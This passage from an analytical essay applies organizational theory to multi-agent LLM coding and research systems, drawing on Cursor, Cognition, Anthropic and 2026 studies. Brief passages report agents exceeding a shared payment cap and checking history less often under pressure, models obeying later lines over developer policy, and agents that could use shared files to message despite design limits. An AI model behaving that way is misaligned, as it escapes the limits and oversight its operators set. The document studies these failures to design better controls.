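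Cursor also tried an agent it called an integrator, which checked quality and merged everyone's changes. Hundreds of workers had to pass their work through it, and it soon became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. Unlike Galbraith's integrators, this agent had to approve everyone's work. That made it more like the overloaded director in the invented firm, so its failure is weak evidence about whether persuasion and expertise can coordinate agents.

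In the resulting design, workers have no information about the larger project and never communicate with each other. Each one edits its own copy of the code and sends a single report to the planner that requested the work. The report includes results, concerns and unexpected findings, and it can cause a planner that had finished to resume planning. The design is close to a plain tree, but the workers' changes go into the same program, so one worker can break what another is building.

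Cursor at first required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors. A small mistake could then stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and have an agent clean up the code before release. Lin calls this "slack", in much the same sense as Galbraith does.

The system ran for a week while building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Nobody had to intervene, but the browser was far from finished. A Cursor engineer, Jonas Nelle, told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

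### Lateral links return

Cursor's later work suggests that it had removed too much. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle merge conflicts, which occur when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. By July he had reversed this view, writing in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that workers are bad at resolving conflicts and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

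A separate agent now settles these conflicts. It is closer to an integrating role than the original integrator was, because it handles only conflicting changes and belongs to neither side. But it makes the decision itself, so it has more authority than Galbraith's integrators have.

Planners had a harder problem. Sometimes two planners built the same thing in different ways without knowing about each other. Cursor now tells planners never to assign the same decision to two branches, which makes tasks more self-contained. Other times, two planners knew about each other but kept reversing each other's changes. Lin attributes this to "two pictures of reality" that no merging software can reconcile, much as Daft and Lengel thought a computer system couldn't settle a dispute about what figures mean. Cursor's agents now record design decisions in shared documents, and if two decisions contradict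 each other, another agent reconciles them.

Agents are also allowed to change important code outside their own task if they leave a comment explaining why. Other parts of the program may then fail to compile, meaning that the computer can't turn them into a working program. The agents working on those parts see the error, find the comment and adapt. The equivalent in the pump factory would be an alarm on every part that no longer fitted the new bracket, with the designer's note attached. No message has to go through a common superior, and only the affected agents need to read the comment. But the method depends on a compiler to detect the mismatch, and there is no comparable check to alert a worker that a sibling has used "fill" in a different sense.

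Cursor compared its old and new systems by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor gave the agents no internet access and didn't tell them about the test suite it used to grade them. The table shows the runs in which the model Grok 4.5 did all the work.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in about two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
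| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, three of them for the same function | 9 |

Cursor paused the old system because it was getting worse. It had made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, and Lin thinks most of them were wasted effort. If so, commits per hour may also be a poor measure of the browser project's output. With four different combinations of models, the new system passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests after four hours and eventually passed all of them. The old system had passed between 11 and 77 per cent by the four-hour mark.

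This is the best comparison in any of these companies' reports, because both systems had the same models, task and time. But it can't show which change helped, because Cursor had also rewritten its instructions, replaced the software that stores the code, added several kinds of reviewer and given all agents a short guide that they write themselves. The new system cost between $1,339 and $10,565 per run, and most of that difference came from the price of the models. The cheapest combination used Cursor's own Composer 2.5 for the workers. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion, as The Decoder reports in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. Cursor therefore had an interest in showing that cheaper models are good enough.

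Cognition also changed its position, though by less. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) accepts additional agents as long as only one agent writes the code. In one design, a form of direct contact, a cheaper model can consult a stronger one. The cheaper model, SWE-1.5, wasn't good at choosing when to consult the stronger one or what to consult it about. Cognition got better results when the cheaper model sent a broad question with a copy of everything it had read, which a strict limit on input would not allow. Yan reports that consultation worked well between two strong models, but he gives no figures.

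For larger tasks, a manager agent divides the work among child agents. Cognition had to teach the child agents to send the manager messages to pass on to other agents, because they didn't do so by default. Yan calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction". However, he lists as unsolved the problem of how one child agent can report a discovery that should change the others' work, which is the same problem the machinist with the cracked bracket had.

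Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it introduced agent teams as an option in Claude Code, its coding tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, team members share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly, while subagents report only to the main agent. Teams combine direct contact with something like a task force. Anthropic recommends them when agents need to share findings or challenge each other, and still recommends subagents for short tasks where only the result matters. Teams cost more because each member is a separate copy of Claude.

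Agent teams also have a shared list from which agents claim tasks, as Cursor's first design did, but Anthropic's documentation describes agent teams as experimental, and they are off by default. *Claude Code Agent Teams* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Morph, mentions delays in updating task status. It also cites a project in which 16 Claude agents spent two weeks and about $20,000 writing a 100,000-line C compiler that passed 99 per cent of a standard set of tests. These figures can't show whether messages between agents helped. Yan points out that projects like this compiler and Cursor's browser have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

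### Reviewers that see less

Some developers have improved checking by withholding information. At Cognition, one agent writes code and another reviews it without having seen the user's instructions or the first agent's work. Yan says the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. He thinks it does better with an empty context because it has less to read and has to work out what the code does from the code alone. He doesn't report how many bugs a reviewer with the full context would find. The writing agent can reject findings that conflict with what the user wanted, so the reviewer's influence depends on its expertise, as an integrator's does.

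*Artificial Organisations* describes a stricter version for writing documents. One agent, the Composer, drafts a text from sources. A second, the Corroborator, checks the draft against those sources. A third, the Critic, judges whether the draft is clear and complete but has no tool for opening the sources, so it can't use them to work out what a poor explanation was meant to say. Either reviewer can send the draft back. The Corroborator meets Agachan and colleagues' condition for this power because it can verify what it rejects.

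The system took on 474 projects and completed 69 per cent of them, at an average model cost of $0.29 per completed project. The Corroborator judged that 52 per cent of 733 documents contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support. In one project, the Composer had to write a literature review from a search record of only titles, authors and short extracts. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. A later version listed the papers accurately, but the Critic gave it 28 out of 100 because it wasn't a review. The Composer then refused to invent a synthesis and suggested four alternatives, and this response scored 85.

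Tossing a coin would produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that *Artificial Organisations* treats as a sign of real quality control. Nobody checked the verdicts systematically or ran the system with a Critic that could read the sources. The improvement in quality, 79 per cent on average, is based on the Critic's own scores. The system also drafted the paper, under human direction. The results show that developers can build and run such restrictions cheaply, but not that the restrictions caused the improvement.

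Developers can enforce access limits more strictly on agents than on employees, since an agent can't open a file without a tool for doing so. But even if a design bars lateral contact, agents that can write to the same file or website could use it to exchange messages.

The companies keep records mainly to find out why a system is failing. Cursor logged every message, action and output with the time, and used its own AI tools to search the logs for patterns. It found that many agents were running the same command at once and blocking each other. Anthropic also traces its agents' decisions, but to protect users' privacy it doesn't monitor what individual conversations contain. For agents that change files or data over many steps, it recommends checking whether they reached the right final state, because different sequences of steps can be equally valid. That makes sense for a program with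 a good set of tests, but factored cognition is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check directly, so an inspector has to judge the steps.

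## Each lateral device applied to bounded, inspectable workers

A parent has to find out whether an app gained active users last year. Its only source is the company's sixty-page report, which it splits evenly among six workers. In worker 2's pages, an active user is anyone who opened the app during a month, and the January figure is 1.2 million. In worker 5's pages, only people who bought something count as active users, and the December figure is 900,000. Both workers report their figure correctly but leave out the definition. The parent concludes that the app lost a quarter of its active users, although the figures measure different things.

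In this invented case, each worker can read at most 5,000 words. Its instructions take up 200 words and its ten pages about 3,000, which leaves about 1,800 for messages. Each reply is limited to 200 words, so the parent reads at most 1,200 words from the six workers. Workers may pass parts of their pages to helpers, so each of the six workers can head a small branch.

### Solutions without lateral links

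Galbraith's other three responses to overload can all help here. Slack can mean accepting a looser standard. If the parent only needed to know whether the app had more than half a million active users, either figure would give the right answer and nobody would have to notice the clash. But the parent is asking about growth, and ignoring the clash could make a rise look like a fall.

The parent could also split the report so that one worker gets every passage about user numbers. This makes the task self-contained, but somebody has to find the passages first, and a program that searches for "active user" would miss a table headed "monthly customers". *DocETL* (2024), a paper on processing complex documents, describes another option, extracting information about the whole document before splitting it and giving each piece the context it needs. Here, six workers could first each list the definitions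 in their pages in 50 words. Six new workers would then read the same pages and the combined list, which raises the workers' total reading from 19,200 words to 40,200.

The third response is to send the parent more information, as Boeing did with its central schedule. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard form for this purpose. The system divides a long text among model calls that never contact each other. Each call fills in a form with the facts it extracted, its reasoning, its answer and a confidence score out of five. If the forms are too long for one call to read, other calls merge them into fewer forms with the same four parts.

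With a Llama 3 model that could take in about 8,000 tokens, the system averaged 68.7 points on nine kinds of long-text task. LongAgent, an earlier method in which a leader groups the workers' answers and picks one from each group at random, averaged 53.8 with the same model. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instructions for scoring confidence consistently, the average on English comprehension tasks fell from 41.2 to 39.2. When they also removed the form, it fell to 25.9, so the form seems to have mattered more than the scoring instructions.

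Confidence scores wouldn't help the parent reconcile the two active-user figures, because workers give high scores to claims that their text fully supports, and both figures are fully supported. A form with an extra line for the definition of every reported quantity would probably solve the problem. If the form adds 100 words to each reply, the parent reads 1,800 words instead of 1,200. It sees the two definitions and asks worker 5 how many people opened the app in December. Worker 5 then either finds a comparable number or reports that its pages don't contain one.

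This solution passes the four tests for a new channel: its input is bounded, its record is complete, an inspector can judge its output from that record, and the requester is known. A lateral device is therefore worth adding only where such a form is not enough. For example, nobody may have foreseen that definitions would matter, or the first parent to see both figures may be many levels up and receive only a number from each side.

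### Questions to siblings and liaison workers

*OrgAgent* (2026), a paper on organizing language models like a company, notes that research on functional, hierarchical and matrix structures mainly concerns people and doesn't explain how to set up such structures among language models. Any application of Galbraith's devices to these models therefore relies largely on argument, with some support from experiments on similar arrangements.

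For direct contact, a worker can ask a sibling a question of at most 50 words and get an answer of at most 100. The parent gives worker 2 a 100-word list of what its siblings cover, so that it can tell which one to ask. A copy of worker 5 answers, while the original continues its work and reads nothing extra. If worker 2 may ask two questions, its total input rises from 3,200 to 3,600 words. The software stores the messages, and an inspector can check worker 2's reply against them. Neither the copy nor the original has two requesters, because the copy serves worker 2 and the original serves the parent. The original never sees the exchange, so worker 2 has to mention the clash in its own reply.

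With these limits, direct contact passes all four tests, but it might not catch this clash. Worker 2 has no reason to ask anyone about the term, because its pages define it clearly. Requiring workers to ask about every term they report would produce many pointless questions, and the *Ask on Demand* experiments suggest that turning down weak requests matters. Direct contact suits a worker that already has a doubt better, like the one that wondered about gaps between dimes.

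The content of an answer matters as much as who gives it. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four copies of a model chose among three options. The facts all four could see favoured a wrong option, and the right one became clear only when they combined facts that only one copy held. Copies that wrote freely on a shared board chose correctly 36.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for copies that could only forward their own facts word for word. A program rejected any forwarded line that didn't match a fact in the task.

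When the copies could attach comments to the facts, accuracy was 88.1 per cent, and in one case an argument misled even a copy that had every fact. Worker 5 should therefore send the sentence that defines "active user", with its page number, and not its opinion about whether the definitions agree. A program can check that the quotation is exact. The experiment is easier than the six-worker case, though. Most of its tasks had only four private facts, while worker 5 has to choose one sentence from the hundreds in ten pages.

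A liaison worker sees only what two branches have in common. Branches 2 and 5 would each fill in a sheet of up to 150 words with the terms, units and dates behind their figures. The liaison would read these sheets, at most 300 words in total, find that "active user" is defined in two ways, and tell the parent. The liaison easily passes the input test and never needs to open the chapters. It also passes the test about requesters as long as it answers only to the parent. If both branches could give it instructions, it would need a rule for choosing between them.

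Six branches form 15 pairs, so a liaison for every pair would mean 15 workers reading 4,500 words in total. The parent could read all six sheets itself for 900 words. A liaison makes sense only if two branches have far more to settle than the others and the parent is short of attention. Here the parent doesn't know in advance which two branches those are, and with plain replies of 200 words it could have 24 children before it reached its limit.

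The closest test is another experiment by He and colleagues, in which no copy could read enough messages to see every fact. In one version, the researchers gave each copy a card listing whom to read and what to forward, so that one copy relayed facts to another. These groups chose correctly in 80.2 per cent of cases, compared with 68.9 per cent for groups that had to arrange their own relays, which also used nearly four times as many tokens. This supports fixing a liaison's route in advance, although the relays passed on facts in full and didn't compare two sets of definitions.

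### Joint workspaces that outgrow their readers

In a task force, workers 2 and 5 would share a temporary page with worker 6, whose chapter uses the December figure in a forecast. If each posts up to 100 words in each of three rounds, the page can reach 900 words. Each member would have at most 4,100 words to read, including its own chapter and instructions, which is below the limit.

If all six workers join, the same three rounds produce 1,800 words, and every member is exactly at its limit of 5,000. A fourth round would take them all to 5,600. In general, with n members, r rounds and messages of m words, each member has to take in

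n × r × m

words on top of its own piece. If the group doubles in size and also needs twice as many rounds, everybody has four times as much to read.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives a similar limit for a single reader. If N agents each send a message of m tokens to one central agent that can read W tokens, then Nm can't exceed W. In a tree with b children per parent, only bm has to stay within W, so the organization can grow without any parent reading more. A joint workspace loses this advantage because every member becomes a central reader, and the messages accumulate from one round to the next.

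There are several ways to keep the page within the limit, but each has drawbacks. A fresh copy could take each worker's place, with a 300-word extract instead of the chapter. Six such copies could hold seven rounds, but they couldn't answer questions about passages outside their extracts. Somebody could summarize the page after each round, but a summary such as "both chapters count monthly users" would hide the clash. Or the software could show only the most recent part, in line with Ought's proposal to fix the size of the visible part of any workspace. But a worker that stays for the whole discussion still reads more and more in total, and one that joins late may see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

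The safest task force is therefore small and brief, with limits on the number of members and rounds and on message length. It should also begin with quotations. He and his colleagues tried a version of the shared board in which a member could post an analysis only after reading every fact. When the task force closes, it sends the parent a short result with the quotations behind it. Under these limits it passes the input and record tests, and its members serve the parent that called them together. The test of whether an inspector can judge the output is harder to pass, because judging one message from the third round may require reading everything posted before it. In direct contact, there are only two messages to read.

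Results for open discussion are mixed. On the hidden-facts tasks, the group that wrote on the shared board did better than a majority vote among separate copies using the same number of tokens. That vote is easy to beat, because copies with only part of the facts mostly chose the wrong option. But at least one of the separate copies would have been right on about 70 per cent of the tasks, while the group agreed on the right option in only 36.9 per cent. Two rounds of debate raised the group's result to 68.8 per cent. Adding a third round and a hint that the facts were split raised it to 84.1 per cent, but forwarding facts still did better and used fewer tokens.

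As a team, the six workers would keep a common page of definitions for the whole job, and perhaps for later reports. At 30 words each, 60 entries would fill the 1,800 words a worker has to spare. The software could show pointers in place of most entries, but then a worker would have to guess which ones to open. The page also changes while workers use it. If worker 2 redefines "active user" on Tuesday, an answer from Monday may now be wrong even though nobody edited it.

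A team's page fails the fourth test for the same reason as the shared page of facts on which a worker changed the volume of a dime. It would pass if one worker, answering to the parent, made all the changes and the others could only propose them and read numbered versions. But that is closer to a vertical information system than to a team, because the members of a team decide jointly, and the page fails the test because they do.

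### Advice and budgets

An integrator reads across the branches and gives advice that nobody has to follow. In the six-worker case, it could read all six 300-word forms and have room left to open ten pages of the report. With a single parent above all six workers, this mostly duplicates the parent's own reading. An integrator is more useful in a deep tree, where workers 2 and 5 might be many levels below their common ancestor.

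In Agachan and colleagues' terms, an integrator needs communication links to the other workers but not authority links, which would oblige them to obey it and so make it a second parent. When it advises that two passages clash, it should quote both, so that an inspector can judge the advice without reading the other branches. Advice that nothing clashes is harder to check, because the inspector would have to read everything the integrator read.

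A bounded integrator also can't cover a large tree alone. It has room for 16 forms, so 96 branches would need six integrators. If each takes a separate group of 16, they can compare 720 of the 4,560 possible pairs of branches, or about 16 per cent. A better arrangement has a program sort the entries by term and send every definition of a given term, such as "active user", to the same integrator. This would catch branches that define the same term differently, but it could miss branches that use different terms for the same thing.

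In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, the manager who could only comment got slightly better reports than the one who could demand revisions, which is some evidence for advice without command. Cursor's integrator became a bottleneck because every change had to wait for its approval. An adviser that works alongside the other workers would avoid this, since the parent can answer without the advice if it comes too late.

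The linking role adds a budget. Suppose the parent has 100 calls, gives 15 to each of six workers and gives the last ten to a linking worker. If the December figure needs more research, the linking worker can allot calls to it. This fits how a plain tree already allots calls. But if two linking workers can each draw on the same ten calls, each may approve eight without exceeding its own limit, and together they will have used sixteen.

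In *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in simulated businesses, agents could make payments within their own approval limits, but their combined payments broke the organization's cap in 47 of 60 trials. Under more pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. Telling each linking worker to watch the total is therefore not enough. A simple program should track the balance and refuse any call that would exceed it.

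A budget can also give the linking worker authority. If it grants worker 5 extra calls only on condition that worker 5 adopts worker 2's definition, it is directing worker 5. In a firm this is hard to avoid, because Ellen Fisher has to buy time from the existing manufacturing department. With language models, the linking worker can use its budget to start a fresh worker on the same ten pages and give it the new question. The fresh worker reads about 3,200 words and has a single requester, while worker 5 continues undisturbed. This version passes all four tests.

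### A worker with two parents

In a matrix, worker 5 has two parents. The chapter parent is responsible for an accurate account of worker 5's ten pages, and the terminology parent is responsible for making every chapter use words the same way. Worker 5 can't follow both parents' instructions when the chapter parent tells it to give the number of active users in one sentence, in the chapter's own terms, and the terminology parent tells it to use "active user" only for people who opened the app.

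The matrix keeps the reading manageable, since a second set of instructions adds 200 words to worker 5's input and the terminology parent can work from the six short sheets. The software can also record everything. But the matrix fails the fourth test because worker 5 can no longer tell whose request it is answering. It therefore also fails the third, because an inspector who sees both instructions can't say which one a good worker would have followed.

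*Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (2026) argues that any additional dimension in a matrix increases conflict. It measures the total size of the effects that a process, system or role has on an organization's objectives. If M is the total before the change and the values b are the effects on the new objectives, the new total is

M′ = M + Σ|b|

The total size grows, but the net effect may hardly change because gains on one objective offset losses on another. This argument rests on definitions and seems too strong. If both parents want the same wording, no loss has to be offset. Conflict rises only when the new objectives compete with the old ones, as they do for worker 5.

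Language models may settle such conflicts arbitrarily. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 models contradictory instructions in 1,080 scenarios. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first between 72 and 95 per cent of the time. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23 to 63 per cent of the time. Worker 5's choice could therefore depend on which parent's text the software pasted in first.

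Telling the worker who ranks higher may not be enough either. When later lines conflicted with a policy in the opening message reserved for the developer's instructions, every Qwen model that Laddha and colleagues tested followed the later lines most of the time. gpt-oss showed a different pattern, so a rule that works with one model may fail with another. A program should apply the ranking by removing the lower-ranked instruction before the worker sees anything.

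Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their software rejects any team in which more than one role is accountable for the result. In small experiments, moving the label "accountable" from one agent to another changed the outcome only when the final work passed through that agent. So a ranking between two parents probably has to determine who receives and approves the work, not just appear in their job descriptions.

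The parents could instead divide the subject matter, with one deciding questions about words and the other deciding questions about facts. But the definition of "active user" determines the number, so this dispute involves both. Strictly ranking the parents avoids the dispute but makes the lower-ranked parent an adviser.

With language models, another solution is to give each parent its own copy of worker 5. The chapter parent's copy reports 900,000 active users. The terminology parent's copy reports 900,000 buyers and notes that its pages don't give the number of people who opened the app. The extra copy adds about 3,200 words of reading. Neither copy is confused about whom to serve, and the disagreement goes up the hierarchy, as it would in any firm, to the parents' common superior, who can see both answers and decide. This arrangement passes the tests, but no worker has two bosses any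 more, so it is really two trees covering the same pages.

The middle column below gives the version of each device that passes the four tests. Nobody has run these designs with inspectors and counted the errors they catch, so the case for them rests on argument. The last column gives the closest results from experiments with language models.

| Device | Version that passes the tests | Closest test |
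|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Two short questions, answered by a copy with exact quotations | Forwarding exact facts did far better than open discussion |
| Liaison role | Compares two short sheets and reports to one parent | Relays with fixed routes beat relays that agents arranged themselves |
| Task force | Few members, quotations first, a fixed number of rounds | A shared board did far worse than forwarding facts; longer debates came closer |
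| Team | None, unless a single worker makes all the changes | No close test |
| Integrating role | Advice that quotes both passages | A manager who could only comment did slightly better than one who gave orders |
| Managerial linking role | Hires fresh workers from a budget that a program controls | Separate spending limits failed to protect a shared cap |
| Matrix structure | None, unless a program ranks the parents or each gets its own copy | The order of conflicting instructions often decided which one won |

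### A strict tree or added links

The best experimental evidence for a strict tree comes from a task similar to the sixty-page report. The researchers spread the answers to questions over a collection of documents that no agent could read in full. Four agents that organized themselves opened many of the same documents and were 20.0 per cent accurate. When the researchers had three agents divide the documents and a fourth combine the findings, accuracy rose to 93.0 per cent, with slightly fewer tokens. Agents that followed a plan the model had written beforehand reached 86.1 per cent. The agents in the successful groups still communicated, but who would read which documents had been decided in advance.

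Self-organization also took a lot of effort in the hidden-facts experiments, where agents could give each other their rights to read messages. The agents spent about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, mostly on negotiating transfers and waiting. Only one of the six models often gave a single agent enough reading rights to see every fact. If a designer relies on workers to form their own lateral relations, most models may fail to do so.

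A tree also limits the damage from interruptions. *Artificial Organisations* cites a 1962 calculation by Simon in which, with even a modest chance of interruption, building something from finished sub-assemblies is about four thousand times faster than building it in one go, because an interrupted builder loses only the unfinished part. If a call fails in a tree, the parent can repeat that call and keep the other replies, whereas a task force that loses a member in its last round may have to start again. But the calculation assumes that finished parts stay finished, and worker 5's reply needs more work as soon as somebody notices the clash.

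The argument for links starts from the information a tree loses as answers pass upward. In Liu and colleagues' model, parents take a majority vote among their children's yes-or-no answers, each of which may arrive wrong. Suppose each parent has three children whose answers are independent and only slightly better than chance. The vote increases that advantage by half. But if more than one in six answers arrive wrong, the errors take away more than the vote adds, and after many levels the result is no better than tossing a coin. Copies also share blind spots, which makes the vote even less useful. Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions, so their work shows how a deep tree can fail but not how often real ones do.

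An exact quotation sent straight from worker 5 to worker 2 skips these levels. On the hidden-facts tasks, four agents that forwarded facts did slightly better than one agent that had all the facts from the start and the same token budget (95.9 against 94.2 per cent). This seems inconsistent with the view that links only add overhead. However, all four agents knew the question, and somebody had already reduced the material to short, relevant facts.

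These results are compatible. Dividing the documents worked where designers could tell in advance how to split the reading, and forwarding worked where each agent held something the others needed. The sixty-page report has some of both features, because its pages are easy to divide but the meaning of "active user" matters in more than one part. I expect a tree to do well here if its form has a line for definitions. The case for a link is stronger when the clash is one that nobody thought to put on the form.

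### Changing the structure over a fixed record

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, August 2026) proposes that software assemble a different group of agents for each task and dissolve it afterwards, instead of designers choosing one permanent structure. The group can be a single worker, parallel workers, a tree or a mixture. The records and the rules about who may change them stay the same. Working material goes into a temporary store, while the decision log, approved documents and reviewed knowledge each have a permanent one. Agents can message each other only to point to something in the records.

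The proposal also separates wide reading access from the power to change work. Operators do the work and see only what their task requires. Supervisors can read widely, but can only raise a warning or stop a task. Reviewers can approve or change work, but see the material for a decision only when the software calls on them. In the six-worker case, a supervisor would notice the two definitions and send a warning that points to both passages. A reviewer would open those passages and order a corrected figure, and the software would set up a new task for it. The supervisor does an integrator's job, and worker 5 never gets instructions from two sources.

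Much of this fits the four tests. Zhu limits how many outputs one agent may combine, and ties each worker to one task with a budget and an expiry date. To pass the record test, however, the system would also have to keep rejected drafts. The log stores hashes, which are short codes computed from texts. An inspector can use them to confirm which text an agent used, but not to restore it. Zhu acknowledges this and keeps approved documents separately, but treats the temporary store as disposable. If a rejected draft influenced worker 5 and the system then deleted the draft, an inspector couldn't see what worker 5 had read.

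Choosing the structure is also hard. The software is supposed to consider how closely the parts of a task depend on each other, but nobody knew that worker 2's and worker 5's pages shared a term until somebody had read both. The structure can adapt to that clash only after a supervisor finds it. The results on self-organization support Zhu's decision to have software assign the roles, but they don't test whether changing the structure partway through a task helps.

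Zhu has built a prototype and tried it on small samples, but does not claim that it outperforms other systems. The paper proposes a useful measure, the number of faulty later outputs divided by the number of original faults. If worker 5's mislabelled figure spoils three later replies, the ratio is three. Researchers could plant the same mislabelled figure in many runs and compare the ratio for a strict tree, a tree with direct contact and a tree with an integrator. Zhu predicts that separate reviewers and supervisors will catch more defects when the stakes are high, but may not be worth using in routine work.
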